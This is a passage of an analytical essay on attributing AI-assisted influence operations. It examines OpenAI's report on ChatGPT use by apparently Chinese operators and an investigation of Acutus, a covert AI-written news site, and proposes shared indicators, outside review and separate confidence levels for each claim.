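- **ChatGPT produced the material.** OpenAI had the prompts and the output, and it found posts on X with the same text and images. This is close to certain.
- **The users were probably in China.** They wrote in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. Those signs alone would also fit Chinese speakers elsewhere, but the users had ChatGPT edit work reports that gave OpenAI more to go on.
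- **They worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients.** OpenAI called this likely. It did not name the company or publish the passages that pointed to it, so outsiders can't judge the claim.

The other group, Tech and Tariffs, made cartoons and comments criticising American trade and technology policy. Its users wrote like people connected to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to.

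OpenAI also tied this group to X accounts that claimed someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. ChatGPT had apparently not written those posts, so OpenAI's own records were of little use and it relied on the accounts' public behaviour. The accounts had reposted material from the Tech and Tariffs group, and accounts from both sets had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. The accounts that quoted it were all new and had few or no followers. This is reasonable evidence of coordination, and X appears to have suspended the accounts independently. But OpenAI was judging an accusation against itself when it declared the claims about user data "entirely false".

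OpenAI's stake in the findings doesn't make them wrong, and parts of the report went against its interest. It put the activity in Category 1, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, and found little or no engagement with most of the posts. It acknowledged that the operators had exploited existing concerns about energy prices and linked to legitimate news.

Bias is more likely to have affected which case OpenAI chose and how it presented it. Hardly anyone saw the campaign, but OpenAI considered it significant because it showed Chinese operators testing arguments against AI infrastructure, "a foundation of US technological leadership". A reader could easily conclude that opposition to data centres is a Chinese invention. Pamment and Smith describe a similar case. In 2018 Facebook removed a group that an adversary had created to promote a demonstration, but hundreds of real people had signed up, and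 the adversary could hardly have caused their grievance. OpenAI's evidence likewise concerns particular accounts and does not show whether an American who complains about her electricity bill is right.

### The Acutus investigation

Two months earlier, *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) had made an accusation from the other side of the argument about AI. The investigation, published in Model Republic on April 24, suggested that OpenAI's political allies were using a covert news site against the industry's critics. The anonymous site, The Wire by Acutus, called its work independent reporting and had published 94 articles in less than four months.

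Johnston started from an email in which "Michael Chen" asked Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, for written answers. Searches found no reporter of that name connected to Acutus. Johnston then ran the site's articles through Pangram, which classified 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly so and three articles as human. The 28% could include human articles that a model had corrected, given how Pangram handled lightly polished texts in Saha and Feizi's test.

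The website's public code was better evidence than Pangram's results. It contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and settings for an "AI interviewer", and the site's database kept some of the AI's original wording beside suggested edits. This material would show that the site was built to generate articles even if Pangram had been wrong about many of them. Anyone could look at it while the site left it exposed.

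The database also recorded how quickly someone had approved the articles. A median of 44 seconds passed between the first correction and the last, and publication followed a median of ten seconds later. The site published 42 articles that the automated reviewer had marked as needing revision. Timestamps like these would undercut any claim to the EU's exception for human review.

Johnston also had a witness, Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor who had written on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he described as the work of independent journalists. His post confirms that the site sought comments from real people, but like the researchers "Mia Clark" hired, he apparently didn't know who was behind it.

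The evidence about who ran Acutus is circumstantial but fairly strong. Only four posts on X had linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Several articles favoured interests on Novus's client list, and one quoted Hynes without mentioning any connection. The overlap with his clients makes it less plausible, though still possible, that he was just a publicist sharing friendly coverage from a site he doesn't control.

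The link to OpenAI is much weaker. Novus lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on US elections). Leading the Future has $125 million, mainly from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm a16z. These relationships don't prove that Leading the Future ordered any articles. Targeted Victory has other clients, and a donation by OpenAI's president isn't a payment by OpenAI.

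The site's subjects also point to Novus more than to a single AI sponsor. Only about 15% of the articles covered AI. Others helped the pharmaceutical industry, cryptocurrency firms and Republican Senate candidates. Johnston suggested that the operators might have used OpenAI's own models, but nothing in the code he described identified a model. OpenAI could search its records for the articles, though it would then be investigating an accusation about its own allies.

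Johnston wrote "If I'm right" before his main conclusion, but he wrote in the headline that the super PAC was apparently funding the site. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* described the connection as "not a smoking gun". Tom's Hardware repeated the chain of connections from Acutus to Leading the Future, which gave the story more readers but no independent evidence.

OpenAI and Leading the Future both distanced themselves from Acutus, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). The site remained online but had published nothing new by August. Johnston's article contains no reply from Hynes, Novus or Targeted Victory. The halt in publishing is consistent with an operation that had been caught, but a publisher with no link to OpenAI might also have stopped after such publicity. An invoice for the AI articles, or testimony from an employee who knew who commissioned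 them, would be far more informative.

Johnston isn't a neutral observer either, since he wrote that the same political network had targeted him through an anonymous Twitter account. But readers don't have to trust him as much as OpenAI, because most of his evidence was public and they could accept what he found in the code while rejecting his conclusion about the super PAC. For the claim about the Chinese technology company, they have only OpenAI's word.

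Acutus would also fall outside several official standards because it appears to be an American site aimed at Americans. VIGINUM's criteria wouldn't cover a French site aimed at French readers, and the EU matrix deals with channels' ties to foreign states. But Pamment and Smith's grid works just as well for a domestic public relations firm.

### Governments and platforms as interested parties

Pamment and Smith described the problem of attributors having their own interests well before these two cases. They warned that a platform's decision to name an actor can depend on its access to markets and its fear of regulation. Platforms also benefit from presenting operations as isolated anomalies instead of flaws in their services. Private intelligence companies had offered their reports to journalists to gain a foothold in the market or for political purposes.

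Governments have interests too. The study by Smith and colleagues was a joint project of a NATO-affiliated centre and Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications, which supplied most of the data. Its main worked example is a campaign portraying Ukraine as hopelessly corrupt. A monitoring platform had identified 462 Russian-affiliated sources and 223 bots spreading such stories. Smith and colleagues concluded with high confidence (80% or more) that the campaign was between state-shaped and state-coordinated.

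Near-simultaneous posts and instructions from a pro-Russian group called the Digital Army of Russia support part of that conclusion. Other evidence is less independent, because the researchers defined pro-Kremlin channels and stories partly by their agreement with Kremlin propaganda, then counted that agreement as evidence of state involvement. They had no contracts or payment records, and they acknowledge that much of the evidence for state coordination may exist only in private data. "State-shaped" therefore has better support than "state-coordinated". In their conclusions, the researchers change the upper limit to "state-directed", which isn't on their scale.

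The campaign was also about corruption, which Ukrainians rank among their main concerns. A government has an obvious interest in linking such complaints to a foreign enemy, just as OpenAI has an interest in linking complaints about data centres to one.

### Shared indicators

One proposed remedy is to let investigators pool technical evidence before anyone names an actor. VIGINUM developed the idea of an information manipulation set, a collection of tools, behaviours and resources that probably come from the same actor, even if that actor is unknown. Storm-1516 is an example. A working group run by EU DisinfoLab, a research organisation, has built on the idea, and DFRLab presents *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026) as a way to connect isolated incidents and raise standards of evidence. The EEAS already records incidents in the STIX format so that others can compare them.

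This would suit human-edited AI text, because an investigator can record that two sites share a server without deciding whether a person or a model wrote their articles. It would also let an analyst add a new site to a known set without claiming to know who ordered it.

Shared lists can spread mistakes. If one organisation wrongly adds an honest website to one, others may treat the site's stories as further evidence against it. Each entry therefore needs a record of who added it, on what evidence, and whether anyone confirmed it independently. Publishing every indicator would help operators avoid detection, so some lists would have to stay restricted.

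### Outside review

Outside review could help most when evidence is restricted. Smith and colleagues propose secure research environments in which vetted investigators can query sensitive data without taking copies. OpenAI could let such a reviewer read the work reports behind its claim about the Chinese technology company. The reviewer could then confirm or reject OpenAI's judgment of "likely" without publishing the users' private messages.

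Much would depend on who chose the reviewer. Pamment and Smith found that platforms often gave favoured researchers advance notice and suggested examples to them, but withheld the technical data. Researchers who rely on such access are unlikely to contradict the company that provides it. A reviewer would need secure funding and the right to publish a disagreement.

The reviewer should also be able to see cases that the company decided not to publish. Otherwise a provider could describe every published operation accurately but still mislead readers by publishing only those that embarrass its opponents. Companies will resist this on grounds of privacy and commercial secrecy. The privacy concern is serious because their records include conversations by people who have done nothing wrong. A random sample of closed investigations, with users' personal details removed, might be a workable compromise.

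### A separate confidence level for each question

Smith and colleagues recommend that every major claim in a public attribution come with a confidence range, the kinds of evidence behind it and a short explanation of any gaps. This is the easiest remedy and needs no new access to data. For mixed text, it would mean at least four statements, because actor attribution covers both the people who ran an operation and the client who ordered it.

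In the data centre case, OpenAI could have expressed near certainty that ChatGPT was used, high confidence that the operators were in China, moderate confidence about their employer and low confidence about any particular client. These levels are estimates based on what OpenAI published, and it may have had grounds for higher confidence. Stating its confidence levels would have required it to explain its grounds, or at least acknowledge that it was keeping them private.

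Separate grades would make it harder to hide a weak claim behind a strong one. A headline about Acutus could still have reported with great confidence that AI was writing the news, but it would have labelled the link to OpenAI as low confidence. The grades would not stop an organisation with a stake in the attribution from overstating its confidence, and numbers can make a guess look more precise than it is.
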